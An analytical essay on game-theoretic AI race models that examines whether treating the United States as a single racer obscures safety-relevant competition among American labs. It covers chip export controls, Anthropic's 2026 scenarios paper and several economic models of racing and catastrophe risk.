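# Treating the United States as One Racer in AI Race Models

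## The race between countries, the race between American labs, and chip export controls

In an AI race, several developers compete to be first to build very capable artificial intelligence. The phrase covers two simultaneous contests. The United States and China compete as countries, for military strength, export markets and influence over the rules. Five American companies, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, compete with each other for customers, staff and investors. The industry calls companies that build the strongest models "labs". Since October 2022 the US government has restricted China's supply of the advanced chips that labs use to train and run their models.

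Most defenders of chip export controls argue from national security. Some also argue that keeping China well behind makes AI development safer, because a developer with a long lead can take its time instead of hurrying to stay ahead of a close rival. This reasoning comes from mathematical models of races, most of which treat the United States as a single player.

The national lead is the gap between the best American lab and the best Chinese lab, and the domestic gap is the gap between the best American lab and the next American lab. Both can be measured in model capability or in months. Chip denial means using export controls and related measures to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, from China. Its supporters expect it to widen the national lead, but it has no direct effect on the domestic gap. Labs cut corners on safety when they spend less time, computing power or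 care on it than they would if no rival were close. How a wider national lead would affect this corner-cutting inside American labs is an open question.

### Why a close rival makes a developer hurry

A race model is a mathematical game in which players compete to be first to develop a powerful technology. Each player chooses how much effort to put into safety, and that effort slows it down. The fastest player wins. A winner who skimped on safety may cause a disaster, and in many of these models the disaster ruins the losers too.

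Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has nearly finished a powerful system, and four months of testing would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 percent to 5 percent. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the lab can test and still finish first. If the rival is only two months behind, it will finish first while the lab tests. A lab that places no value on the rival's victory then sees an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it skips testing and no chance if it tests, so it rushes even though it knows the danger.

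The calculation changes if the lab minds losing less. In race models, enmity is how much worse a player considers a rival's safe victory than its own. Suppose the lab values a rival's safe victory at 90 percent of its own and believes the rival has tested and carries only the 5 percent risk. Standing back is then worth 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, against 0.80 for rushing, so the lab tests. If it believes the rival is as reckless as the lab would be if it rushed, standing back is worth only 0.9 × 0.80, or 0.72, so the lab rushes. The lab's choice therefore depends on the size of its lead, how much it minds the rival winning, and how careful it thinks the rival is.

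In the example, only the binding rival matters, meaning the competitor whose closeness limits how much the leader can do for safety without losing the lead. Real labs know less about each other's progress than the leader in the example does, and a distant competitor might jump ahead through a lucky discovery, so a lab may reasonably worry about more than its nearest competitor.

### Counting a country as one player

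The unitary-actor assumption is that a whole country acts as one decision-maker with one goal and one level of safety. For some purposes it does little harm. Customs officers enforce chip controls at a national border, and an army can use the best model in the country whichever company built it. Counting the United States as one racer also makes little difference if the only question is which country will have the strongest AI.

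Safety is harder to treat this way, because nobody sets a single American level of it. Five companies make their own decisions, and control of each is in different hands. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, which makes Grok, in February 2026, and Musk controls the combined business. China is not a single racer either, since Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others compete with each other.

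American officials nevertheless talk as if the United States were a single racer. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), collects examples. The White House's AI Action Plan opens with the statement that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance". Vice President Vance has warned that pausing for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has argued that moving too slowly is a greater danger to the military than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully act as people intend. These statements leave out the possibility that a lab is ahead of China but level with its American competitors.

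### What the chip controls forbid and allow

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, released the first broad controls on advanced chips and the equipment used to make them on 7 October 2022 (the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Later rules have tightened the controls in some places and loosened them in others.

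As of December 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes it will refuse applications for the strongest, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The requirement also covers purchases by the foreign units of companies headquartered in China, as the Bureau stressed in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Since 15 January 2026, under the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have judged applications for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips case by case. The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay, ship no more than half as many chips to China and Macau as it ships for use in the United States, and have an independent American laboratory test the chips before they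 leave. Chips brought into the country for the test incur a 25 percent tariff, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). President Trump had announced the looser policy on 8 December 2025. By the end of May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Since 19 November 2026 exporters have also needed a licence for chips bound for any data centre, wherever it is, that rents substantial computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold, given in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is equivalent to roughly 760 H200 chips. The same rule extends licence requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia,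 Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but excludes qualifying American-owned buyers.

Far fewer chips have arrived in China than Washington approved. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped shipping them. Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason. Beijing has restricted H200 imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, and around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong in November awaiting its permission. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Some of China's current chip shortage is therefore the result of Beijing's own policy, and a US lead that depends on the shortage could shrink if Beijing changed that policy.

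Congress may soon take some discretion away from American officials too. Faisal (2026) reported on 4 December, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, which is not yet law, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

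### Anthropic's argument from safety

Among the five labs, Anthropic has made the fullest recent case that a national lead protects safety. Its paper *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published on 14 May 2026, describes two scenarios for that year. In the first, the United States has tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. In the second, Chinese labs have kept access to American chips and models and are only a few months behind. Anthropic wants the first outcome and asks for tighter controls, including an end to Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, which the November rule has since addressed.

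Most of the paper is about surveillance, cyberattacks and military power in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party. The safety argument takes up one short part and involves two channels.

Anthropic writes that if Chinese labs are level with American labs or close behind, private firms in both countries "are likely to feel more pressure to release new models and products faster" and to skip prudent safety measures. A close race could also make lawmakers and officials reluctant to pass policies for responsible AI because they fear falling behind.

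The two channels need separate tests because different people make the decisions. In the firm channel, a lab's executives decide about their own next release and have to consider every close competitor, including American ones. In the government channel, officials can impose a limit on speed or a safety requirement on every American lab at once. Because such a rule slows all the American labs, a lab that obeys it need not lose ground to another American lab, but the country gives up some of its lead over China. Treating the United States as one player is a fair approximation when a government is weighing such a rule, but a poor one when a lab is deciding alone.

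Anthropic's evidence for the firm channel is thin. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. These figures are a reason to worry about Chinese models, but they aren't evidence that American labs become less careful when a Chinese lab gets close. The favourable scenario still has several American companies at the frontier together, yet the safety passage mentions only the closeness of Chinese labs as a source of pressure.

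There is somewhat more evidence on whether a lead makes governments readier to act, and it is mixed. On the day Anthropic published, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol on AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. In *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, Axios reported his remark alongside a Commerce Department estimate that a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, trailed the American frontier by about eight months. Bessent's remark fits Anthropic's view that a lead makes governments readier to act. But the officials whom Arbel and Tokson quote cited China as a reason to regulate lightly when the United States was already ahead. Perhaps a two-year lead would reassure them where eight months does not, or perhaps they would cite China whatever the lead. State governments had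 been more willing to regulate. Axios describes an Illinois bill, supported by both OpenAI and Anthropic, that would require AI labs to report on safety, much as laws in California and New York do.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper within weeks in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He was not convinced that a large American lead necessarily produces safer outcomes. He also argued that tighter chip controls will damage cooperation with China on safety, particularly if regulators come to rely on verification features built into chips. Anthropic plays down this drawback and holds that talks with China go best when the American lead is large. Ding allowed that the controls might still be worth having despite this damage.

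### Three possible effects on the American labs

A national lead might reduce the rivalry among American labs. Their executives may feel less hostile to each other than to a lab under the Chinese Communist Party. If so, a lab could accept an American competitor going first when China is far behind. A long lead would also give Congress room to set a common rule. It would remove an excuse too, since Arbel and Tokson suspect that some labs use the race with China as "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. Without the talk of a race, they expect ordinary commercial competition to continue but to leave developers time to test, if only to avoid liability. Many people in the industry would take a less favorable view of commercial competition, and the essay offers little support for its own.

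A longer lead over China might also do nothing to ease the pressure on American labs. If the rival that sets each leading lab's pace is another American lab, then pushing the best Chinese lab from eight months behind to eighteen doesn't change the competition the leader faces in the near term. Whether this describes the real labs depends on the measured gaps between them, and on whether executives watch their nearest competitor or the one they most dislike.

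A US lead over China might instead intensify competition among American labs. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, Chinese firms compete for almost no customers outside a narrow group of autocracies, which leaves American firms a larger world market to compete for. Chips that Nvidia does not sell to China may also go to American labs and speed all of them up. Ding also cites a race model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which adding a team makes the race more dangerous under some conditions and safer under others, so removing a competitor need not make it safer.

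The effect may differ between the two channels. A two-year lead over China could persuade Congress that the United States can adopt a common rule without falling behind. But until Congress passed one, a lab with an American competitor a month behind would have the same reasons to hurry as before.

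## Theory: models in which each country is one player

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formalized the idea that a racer with a lead can be more cautious. Jeffrey Ding cited its model against Anthropic. The paper was first a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became a journal article in 2016. The model's players are "teams", and the mathematics is the same whether a team is a company or a country.

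### The margin formula

Any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that hits everyone. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

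Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, so a team with enmity of 0 does not care who wins, and a team with enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, and it gives every team the same enmity towards every other.

For the case where all the teams know each other's capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. Only the two most capable teams, the leader and the follower, affect the result. The margin is the difference between their capabilities.

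1. The leader can be safer than the follower by the size of the margin and still finish just ahead. It has no reason to be less safe than that, so the leader's safety equals the follower's safety plus the margin.
2. The follower could win by cutting its safety a little further. Winning is worth its own safety level to it, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − enmity) × the leader's safety. The follower stops cutting when these are equal, so the follower's safety equals (1 − enmity) × the leader's safety.
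3. Substituting this into the equation for the leader gives: leader's safety = (1 − enmity) × leader's safety + margin. Hence enmity × leader's safety = margin, and the leader's safety equals the margin divided by enmity.

Safety cannot exceed 1, so a leader whose margin is as large as its enmity, or larger, takes every precaution.

With a margin of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, for example, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.2. The winner has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. Raising the margin to 0.45 cuts that to 25 percent, and at 0.6 the risk disappears. Halving enmity to 0.3 would also remove the risk, with the margin still at 0.3.

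In this model, chip denial lowers a Chinese team's capability. If that team is the follower, the margin grows and the leader becomes safer. If the leader and follower are both American, chip denial doesn't change the margin. Denial might also raise enmity, which would make the leader less safe. If the margin rose from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rose from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues recommend lowering enmity by building trust "between nations and groups", sharing technology or merging projects.

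A very strict policy might instead remove the Chinese team from the race. How much that helps depends on how many teams there were. Suppose the teams draw their capabilities at random from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1. With two teams, the average chance of disaster is 67 percent, and removing one ends the race. With six teams, say five American labs and one Chinese lab, the chance is 86 percent, and removing the Chinese lab lowers it only to 83 percent. Even this small reduction assumes the Chinese lab was as likely to lead as any other.

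Ding's point that removing a competitor may not help applies when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is higher with five teams (72 percent) than with two (56 percent). If capabilities range from 0 to 5, skill matters much more than corner-cutting, and the risk is lower with five teams (1.3 percent) than with two (3 percent).

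### Models written for governments

Later authors wrote race models specifically for states. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states competing to be the first to use a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. The paper cites the American chip restrictions of autumn 2022 as one of the policies whose effect on global security it aims to understand.

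Each state in this model has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3, which rises by chance over time. At any point it can wait or deploy a version of the technology that its knowledge allows. More powerful versions are more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster, until a state reaches level 3 and can deploy safely. In one numerical example, a state runs an 11 percent risk of disaster if it deploys the most powerful version it can build, and a 1 percent risk if it holds back by one level.

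A state at level 1 has no weaker version to fall back on, so it must either wait or deploy at an 11 percent risk of disaster. If it catches up to level 2, it can deploy a version as powerful as the one it had before at a risk of 1 percent. A close race is therefore sometimes safer than a race with a clear leader. This happens when enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology still has a decent chance of winning, because the laggard then gambles. The leader may take more risk as well, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. When enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up.

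For chip denial, this means a bigger lead is not always safer. Stafford and colleagues find the risk is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that cutting corners would hardly help it. A policy that left China behind but still able to deploy a formidable AI system could be worse than either a close race or one China had no hope of winning. Stafford and colleagues caution against using the result as a general argument for widening or narrowing gaps, and suggest that lowering enmity may work better. Higher enmity never makes the race safer in their model. With three states instead of two, they also find cases in which a race with two leaders and one laggard is safer than one with a single leader.

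The result depends on only three levels of knowledge and on chosen probabilities, so I would not use it to set a threshold for American policy. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and Anthropic leaves it out of its safety argument, which concerns pressure on the leading country. In this model, the most dangerous player is often the country behind.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines what each state knows about the other. They started from the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with two states whose capabilities come from things like GDP or military spending. They added luck, so that the better-performing state is more likely, but not certain, to win. They call the strength of the link between performance and winning decisiveness. In an extremely decisive race their model reduces to the margin formula, and they derive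 the follower's safety level that appears in step 2 above.

Knowing a rival's position can make a race safer or more dangerous. Two states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. In a highly decisive race the second effect is larger, so openness is riskier than secrecy, while in a less decisive race openness is safer. The paper illustrates the harm ignorance can do with the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States hurried to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 and discovered that the Soviets had 4.

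A national lead therefore reassures a government only if the government can see it. Chip controls could make a lead harder to see if they gave Chinese labs a reason to hide their hardware and progress, though Emery-Xu and colleagues do not examine this.

An earlier draft of the same work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), described the players as "firms or states". The later version has only states. The basic equations are the same in both, so the decision to treat a country as one player came from the application, not the mathematics.

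### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two "sovereign agents" competing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every kind of human mental work. The first to deploy pays a development cost and, if the system is safe, takes the prize. If the system is unsafe, both players suffer the same catastrophe. David Tan, a finance researcher at Macquarie University, first released the paper in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

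A player decides whether to go first by comparing it with going second. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same either way, so its size doesn't affect the choice. Suppose the system has an even chance of being safe, deployment costs 1, a catastrophe means a loss of 10 for each player, and the player who comes second gets nothing. Going first is better than going second if the prize is worth more than 2. But going first has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 12, because half the prize must cover the deployment cost of 1 and the expected catastrophe loss of 5. If the prize is worth between 2 and 12, both players want to deploy even though they expect a loss. Tan calls this range the suicide region, and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

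The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys anyway, at the same moment and just as unsafely. If holding back gave the rival time or reason to test its system, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players can settle on safe development when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. In Tan's view, that model describes the period before a race begins, when players can still choose restraint.

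Tan uses two players because economists commonly do so in models of this kind and because it fits the race between the United States and China. Tan accepts that the real race may also include companies and smaller states, but argues that the catastrophe would still cancel between each pair of players. The algebra seems right, but much of the paper's evidence for corner-cutting concerns companies. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI, in May 2024, and safety researchers resigned, complaining that commercial deadlines were taking precedence. Tan also cites Elon Musk, who presented xAI as a correction to two American competitors, OpenAI and Google.

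A long national lead can help in this model. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could weigh risks and benefits as though it were alone. Denying a rival chips might delay it that long. But this would ease the pressure on an American lab only if its American competitors were also far behind. Tan adds that a laggard who sees the leader about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system in desperation, much like the capable laggard in the model by Stafford and colleagues.

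### A follower that learns from the leader

Chip denial works gradually, by slowing a rival's progress, and the models above include little detail about how that happens. *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan, describes it in detail. Its model has one leading country and one follower. Capability runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

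The follower advances through its own research, which depends on its computing power, and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, 10.6 percent in Gan's main case. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped. It exceeds the lead itself, because the follower has less and less to learn as it gets closer and must finish the journey mostly through its own research. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the formula is:

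catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ d

Here d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research when the leader stops. A follower six months behind that relies entirely on its own research catches up in six months. If about 80 percent of its progress comes from diffusion, it takes 12 months.

In the full model, in which AI speeds up research, a follower six months behind also needs 12.0 months to catch a halted leader, and 81 percent of its initial progress comes from diffusion. Gan took the six months and the 12 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI forecasts and scenarios, and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent, so these figures are not measurements. The simple formula gives a diffusion share of 94 percent for a four-month lead and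 58 percent for an eight-month lead.

A follower with as much computing power as the leader closes the six-month gap in only 4.4 months, because the leader covered the same ground earlier with fewer chips. Gan's two cases also differ in diffusion, which the 4.4-month case leaves out. With diffusion, that follower would catch up even faster. The 12-month case assumes a very weak follower, whose own research matches what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power could achieve. Chinese labs probably do better than that. If so, a six-month American lead would give the United States less than 12 months to pause.

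Chip denial slows the follower's own research. Cutting its research speed by a quarter lengthens catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. Halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9 months. Gan treats diffusion as a matter of security at the leading labs, which chip controls do not address. Anthropic's proposal to stop Chinese labs from distilling American models targets diffusion. Separating chip denial from diffusion this sharply is probably a mistake, because a lab needs chips to reproduce an idea or to train on another model's outputs, so chip denial may slow diffusion somewhat too. Gan does not model the cost or feasibility of either policy.

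The paper is mainly about an agreement between the two countries to pause. Even if both comply, they keep accumulating chips, so a follower that secretly restarted would catch up faster the longer the pause had lasted. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. In Gan's illustrative game, in which both countries pay for inspections, the agreement remains worthwhile for about 19 months, or about 11 if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six.

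This gives some support to Anthropic's view that talks with China go best when the American lead is large, since a slower follower leaves more time to respond to cheating. But a large lead may also reduce what the follower gains by cooperating. If the leader expected to get 60 percent of the control at stake in a renewed race instead of half, the agreement would last only about three months. Gan points out that these two effects would work in opposite directions and does not determine which is stronger.

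### When a national safety rule backfires

Gan also simulates rules that the leading country imposes on its own development while the follower keeps racing. The table gives the chance of a global catastrophe under each rule. In the middle column, the danger from both countries ends when either reaches the final level of capability, perhaps because the winner can defend everyone against the other's AI. In the right-hand column, both countries continue to the final level, and each remains dangerous until it reaches that level.

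| What the leading country does | Danger ends with the first arrival | Both countries continue to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Caps the risk in each month | 97% | 99% |
| Lets researchers use only older AI models | 87% | 97% |
| Puts 25% of compute into safety, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| Fixes 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
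| Pauses for 12 months and gives the compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Pauses for 12 months and moves the research compute into safety | 29% | 94% |

Two of the rules raise the chance of catastrophe in the middle column. When Gan ignores the follower, a monthly cap on risk lowers that chance from 75 percent to 65 percent, and a rule that researchers must use older models lowers it to 68 percent. When the follower races, both rules raise the global chance above the 80 percent of an unrestrained race. They slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable and most dangerous, and the follower catches up at that stage. The follower's contribution to the risk rises from 13 percentage points in the unrestrained race to 47 under the cap. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period, or put it in a pause at the start, do much better.

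The backfire depends on the assumption in the middle column. If both countries continue to the end, the cap leaves the risk at 99 percent, and the restriction to older models lowers it slightly. It is hard to say which assumption is closer to the truth because nobody knows whether the first country to build such AI could make the other's harmless. The percentages are illustrative. Gan took the 75 percent starting risk from the AI Futures Project's example and treats it as the upper end of a range.

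I think the more useful result is how much a foreign rival limits a common rule for the American labs. In Gan's model, coordinated labs with no rival abroad would put only 0.06 percent of their compute into capability research, compared with 50 percent at full speed, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. If the foreign follower races, labs that moved so slowly would lose the lead after about 14 months. The best fixed share of compute for capability research is then 2.5 percent, with a 57 percent chance of a global catastrophe. Anthropic's argument about governments is strongest in this situation, because a weaker rival would leave more room for a common rule.

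### When a country can stand for its labs

Treating a country as one player makes sense in the military setting that Stafford et al. and Emery-Xu et al. describe, because a government decides whether to deploy an autonomous weapon and how long to test it. National totals, such as military spending or the number of chips in the country, are reasonable measures of what the government can build.

Governments can also make rules that bind their firms. Through its chip controls, for example, Washington decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. During the Second World War, the US government ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, as a single programme. If it merged the AI labs today, or imposed a common rule on them, the United States would become something close to the single player in Gan's simulations. But these models assume that a government uses this power, and American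 officials who cite the race with China have mostly used it to argue for light regulation.

Ideas spread between American labs, which also supports treating the country as one player. Researchers change employers, and companies study each other's products and papers, so when one lab finds a better training method, the others are likely to have something similar soon. A single line for the American frontier, like the one in Gan's model, may therefore describe the country's capability quite well. But the same spread of ideas weakens the assumption for safety. If ideas spread quickly, the American labs stay close together, and by the margin formula a leader with a close follower cuts safety.

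Counting the country as one player also hides who decides how to use the lead. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the lead chooses the level of safety and has no other use for its lead, whereas real labs have other uses for theirs. In Gan's table, the chance of a global catastrophe with a 12-month pause is 29 percent if the leading country moves its research compute into safety. If it gives the compute to customers instead, the chance is 71 percent, not far below that of an unrestrained race.

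In the United States, the five companies make that choice unless the government makes it for them. Each earns money from customers, and if one moved its compute into safety and the other four did not, it would lose ground to them. Gan's paper does not solve for the choices of labs and governments together, and leaves competition among domestic labs to a separate model.

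## Theory: models in which firms are the players

Economists published several models in 2026 in which the players are companies. Gan wrote one of them as a companion to the two-country model. In these models, a company profits from getting ahead of other companies, and a catastrophe caused by any one company harms them all.

### Splitting resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that compete to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides limited resources, such as computing power, between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its system causes a catastrophe but slows the firm down.

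Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. A firm that makes this shift raises its own chance of winning and lowers its rivals' chances, while all the firms share the added danger. With more firms, each has more rivals to gain from, and its own safety effort has less effect on the industry's risk. A single firm that held the whole pool would have no rivals to gain from.

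The model also has a critical number of firms, above which each firm expects to lose on average, rather than gain, when somebody reaches AGI. Firms race even above that number. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan's suicide region depends on the same reasoning, with two countries instead of firms.

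As an invented example, suppose the prize is worth 1, every firm loses 1 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe equals the share of its resources that the winner spent on speed. A firm that spent everything on speed would have a 1 percent chance of reaching AGI each month. Firms discount the future by 1 percent a month, so a gain or loss counts for slightly less the later it comes.

If each firm chooses its best split given what the others do, the chance of catastrophe is about 24 percent with two firms, 25 percent with three and 27 percent with five. When AGI arrives, each firm's expected gain is 0.14 with two firms and exactly zero with three, so three is the critical number. With five firms, each expects to lose 0.12, but a firm that stayed out while the other four raced would expect to lose about 0.26.

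Giving every firm ten times the resources brings AGI much sooner in every case, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With two firms, the chance of catastrophe falls from 24 to 21 percent. With three it stays at 25 percent, and with five it rises from 27 to 28 percent. Similarly, in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe changes at the critical number of firms.

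The switch happens because a firm deciding how hard to push compares winning now with staying in the race. Extra resources make the race end sooner for everyone. With two firms, the race has a positive expected value, so an earlier end makes staying in more attractive, and each firm spends a larger share on safety. With five firms, the race has an expected loss, and an earlier end makes that loss count for more. Each firm then tries harder to win the prize, which is the only thing that offsets the loss. With three firms, the expected value is zero, so it doesn't matter how soon the race ends.

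This matters for chip denial, which may leave more chips for American labs. Whether the extra chips would make those labs safer depends on which side of the critical number they are on, and nobody has measured that number. In the invented example, halving each firm's loss from a catastrophe raises it from three to four. Dziuda concludes that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have room for both safety and new capability. The three economists also see merit in a cautious public AI project, which could lead private competitors to take more care.

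Polborn, one of the three, had reached a different result about the number of competitors a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete by pushing an unsafe activity further, without knowing the threshold beyond which it threatens everyone's survival. In equilibrium all players push equally far, even if they value the prize differently, and adding players makes them less reckless. Economic theory therefore doesn't settle whether five labs are more dangerous than three, but in both models competition creates danger that a lone developer would not face.

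### How much safety a month of delay must buy

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the competitive pressure on AI labs. The labs cross the same range of capability as the countries in Gan's other model, over a time Gan calls the takeoff period. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months. The lab chooses a constant share of it for capability research, 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

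Having a powerful model in use adds some danger every month, and so does training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A slower lab therefore reaches each dangerous stage with more knowledge but spends longer there. In Gan's calibration, the extra knowledge reduces danger more than the extra time adds to it. If safety research taught the labs nothing, slowing down would only add danger, and even a common rule would not slow them.

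Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the running total of the monthly rate of catastrophe. A total of 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The value of a month, V, is how much one more month of delay lowers that total, so a V of 1 percent means a reduction of 0.01.

At the end of the period one lab wins a commercial prize, Π, and every lab keeps a basic enterprise value, B, if there has been no catastrophe. Gan sets the prize at three times the enterprise value. Arriving early helps a lab win but does not guarantee it. The remaining symbols are:

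- N is the number of domestic labs, three in the main case.
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25 percent.
- κ (kappa) is the sensitivity of the prize to a head start, 0.075 per month. At this value a head start of a year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.
- π (pi) is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, Π ÷ (Π + NB). With three labs it is one half.

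A lab that considers arriving one month earlier compares the following gains and costs.

1. Its chance of winning is 1/N when the labs are level, and a month's head start raises it by κ × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N). For three labs that is about 1.7 percentage points. If B is 1, the prize is 3, so the extra chance is worth 0.05. The lab's whole stake is 1 plus a one-third chance of 3, which makes 2, so the gain is 2.5 percent of the stake. In symbols, it is κ(N−1)π ÷ N.
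2. The lab also receives its stake a month sooner, which is worth r, or 0.25 percent. The total gain is 2.75 percent.
3. Arriving earlier adds danger. Each lab's development produces one Nth of the industry's hazard, so a lab that hurries by a month adds only V ÷ N.
4. The lab keeps speeding up until the added danger equals the gain, so V ÷ N = r + κ(N−1)π ÷ N. Multiplying by N gives V = Nr + κ(N−1)π.

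The right-hand side, Nr + κ(N−1)π, is the racing hurdle. A lab accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers the hazard by at least that much. With three labs the hurdle is 0.75 percent plus 7.5 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

Under a common rule, all the labs arrive together, so none gains an advantage by hurrying, and the industry counts all of the hazard instead of a third of it. The hurdle falls to r, or 0.25 percent, which is 33 times lower than for racing labs. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent and all three labs could delay by a month. Under a common rule, the delay would be worthwhile even if it cut the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while racing labs would refuse it unless it cut the risk by about two points.

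The table shows what happens to the race at each hurdle.

| Who sets the pace | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common rule for all labs | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

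Adding a lab raises the hurdle in two ways. Each lab takes into account a smaller fraction of the hazard, and it has one more rival to win the prize from. These figures apply when the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab instead adds its own hazard, the pressure from the prize peaks at three labs, and each lab may slow down as others join. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs.

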